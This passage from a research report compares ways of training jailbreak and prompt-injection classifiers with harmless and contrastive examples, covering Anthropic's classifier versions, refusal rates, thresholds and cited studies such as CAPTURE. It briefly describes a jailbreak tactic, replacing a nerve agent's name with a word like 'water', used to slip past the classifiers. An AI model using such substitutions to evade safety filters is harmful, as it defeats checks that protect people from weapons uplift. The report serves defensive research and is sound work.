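|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Several kinds of weapon | About 44% |
| Improved version, 2025 | Several kinds of weapon | About 1.74% |
| Final version, 2025 | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |
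| Older design, retrained, 2026 | Several kinds of weapon | 0.073% |
| Successor, 2026 | Several kinds of weapon | 0.05% |

The 0.38-point increase is about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. The successor's 0.05% comes from a month of production traffic, on which it ran without affecting users.

The whole fall can't be attributed to benign data. After the prototype, Anthropic also changed the classification thresholds, the underlying model, the training settings and the amount of data. The final 2025 version also had a narrower task.

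Thresholds probably explain most of the later change in refusal rates. In 2025, Anthropic let the classifiers raise refusals by up to 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations, and refusals on its own traffic rose by 0.38 points. In 2026, it capped the older design's refusals at 0.1% of WildChat, and that design then refused 0.073% of production traffic. Because developers largely choose the refusal rate when they set the threshold, better data should mainly increase the number of attacks caught at a given rate.

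When Anthropic removed the synthetic harmless examples but kept the fixed pool of ordinary ones, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained without them gives higher scores to harmless prompts, so the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and more attacks get through. Removing just one kind of example (ordinary chemistry, unrelated topics or unrelated harms) also made the classifiers worse.

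This is good evidence that the harmless examples helped, although removing them also left less training data. But the harmless examples could not entirely undo what a model had learned earlier. With the same data, classifiers built on a base model did better than those built on a model with safety training. The researchers suggest that safety training had led the second model to classify more content as harmful, such as any discussion of explosives.

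The classifiers still had trouble with disguised vocabulary. In a public challenge in February 2025, one successful tactic was to replace the name of a nerve agent with a word such as "water". Their successor reads each reply together with its prompt, which makes such substitutions easier to detect.

### Problems with contrastive examples

A pair of examples can remove one shortcut and create another. If a dataset contained many harmless prompts about mustard and harmful prompts about mustard gas, the classifier would learn to treat "gas" as a sign of harm and might flag a question about a gas cooker. The developer would need to add harmless prompts about gas as well.

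*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested sexism and hate speech classifiers whose training data included texts that people had minimally edited to change the label. On harmless sentences containing identity or gender terms, these classifiers had more false positives than those trained on the original texts. Edits aimed directly at the sexist or hateful element raised false positives the most, apparently because the classifiers learned to ignore the context around such terms. A more varied set of edits reduced the bias.

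WildGuardMix may have a milder version of this problem. XSTest's prompts are mostly questions, and Rao and colleagues modelled many harmless prompts on its categories. This may partly explain why Tasawong and colleagues found that question words predict the safe label and commands predict harm.

Synthetic text also has its own style, so if a language model writes the harmless examples and people write the attacks, a classifier can learn to recognise the model's prose. Dixon and colleagues' encyclopaedia passages carried a similar risk because they do not read like comments. Using one model to write both classes, as Anthropic did for its synthetic data, should reduce the problem, but the classifier may still work less well on text from people or other models.

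Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, acknowledge that their test of prompt-injection detectors may reflect the style of GPT-4o, which wrote the data. Their own detector, trained on attacks and harmless prompts for particular applications, wrongly flagged at most 2.1% of new harmless prompts for those applications. On NotInject, its false positive rate was 21.0%, compared with 12.7% for InjecGuard, even though the CAPTURE detector's harmless training prompts used trigger words from NotInject.

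*CAPTURE* also reports that InjecGuard missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts in five of six new applications. Reversing every verdict would make the detector almost perfect in those five, so swapped labels seem more likely than a nearly total failure in new contexts.

Developers can also only write examples for the confusions they think of. Li and Liu's token check reduces this problem for single words, but it can't find a shortcut that depends on sentence form or on the relation between a prompt and its reply. Pairs of very similar benign and harmful examples are also hard to label. Anthropic left automatically generated red-teaming examples out of its final 2025 version because the supposedly benign ones were too similar to forbidden content and made the training data noisier.

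### Random samples of real traffic

Random samples of ordinary exchanges avoid several of these problems. They include harmless exchanges that an evaluator might misclassify for reasons nobody foresaw, in people's own words and in realistic proportions. But most ordinary exchanges are easy to classify. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 resembled an attack, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, while a language model could write thousands at little cost.

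Random samples can also hide errors in specialised fields. Anthropic's final 2025 version raised the overall refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but it blocked another 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat. It also flagged 26.1% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, which are easier.

A developer with live traffic can combine the two approaches by collecting exchanges that the current guard flags, labelling them by hand and adding the harmless ones to the training data. These examples are difficult and come from real users. In similar preliminary work, Anthropic added harmless categories that an earlier classifier had refused too often and found that this reduced false positives. Flagged examples over-represent the guard's past mistakes, so the developer still needs a random sample of traffic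 to set the threshold and measure the false positive rate.

It is unclear how many random examples it takes to match the benefit of one contrastive example. Anthropic's ablation is the closest test, because the classifiers kept their pool of ordinary harmless material throughout. But the researchers did not replace the removed synthetic examples with the same number of ordinary ones, and a developer with a fixed labelling budget would need that comparison.
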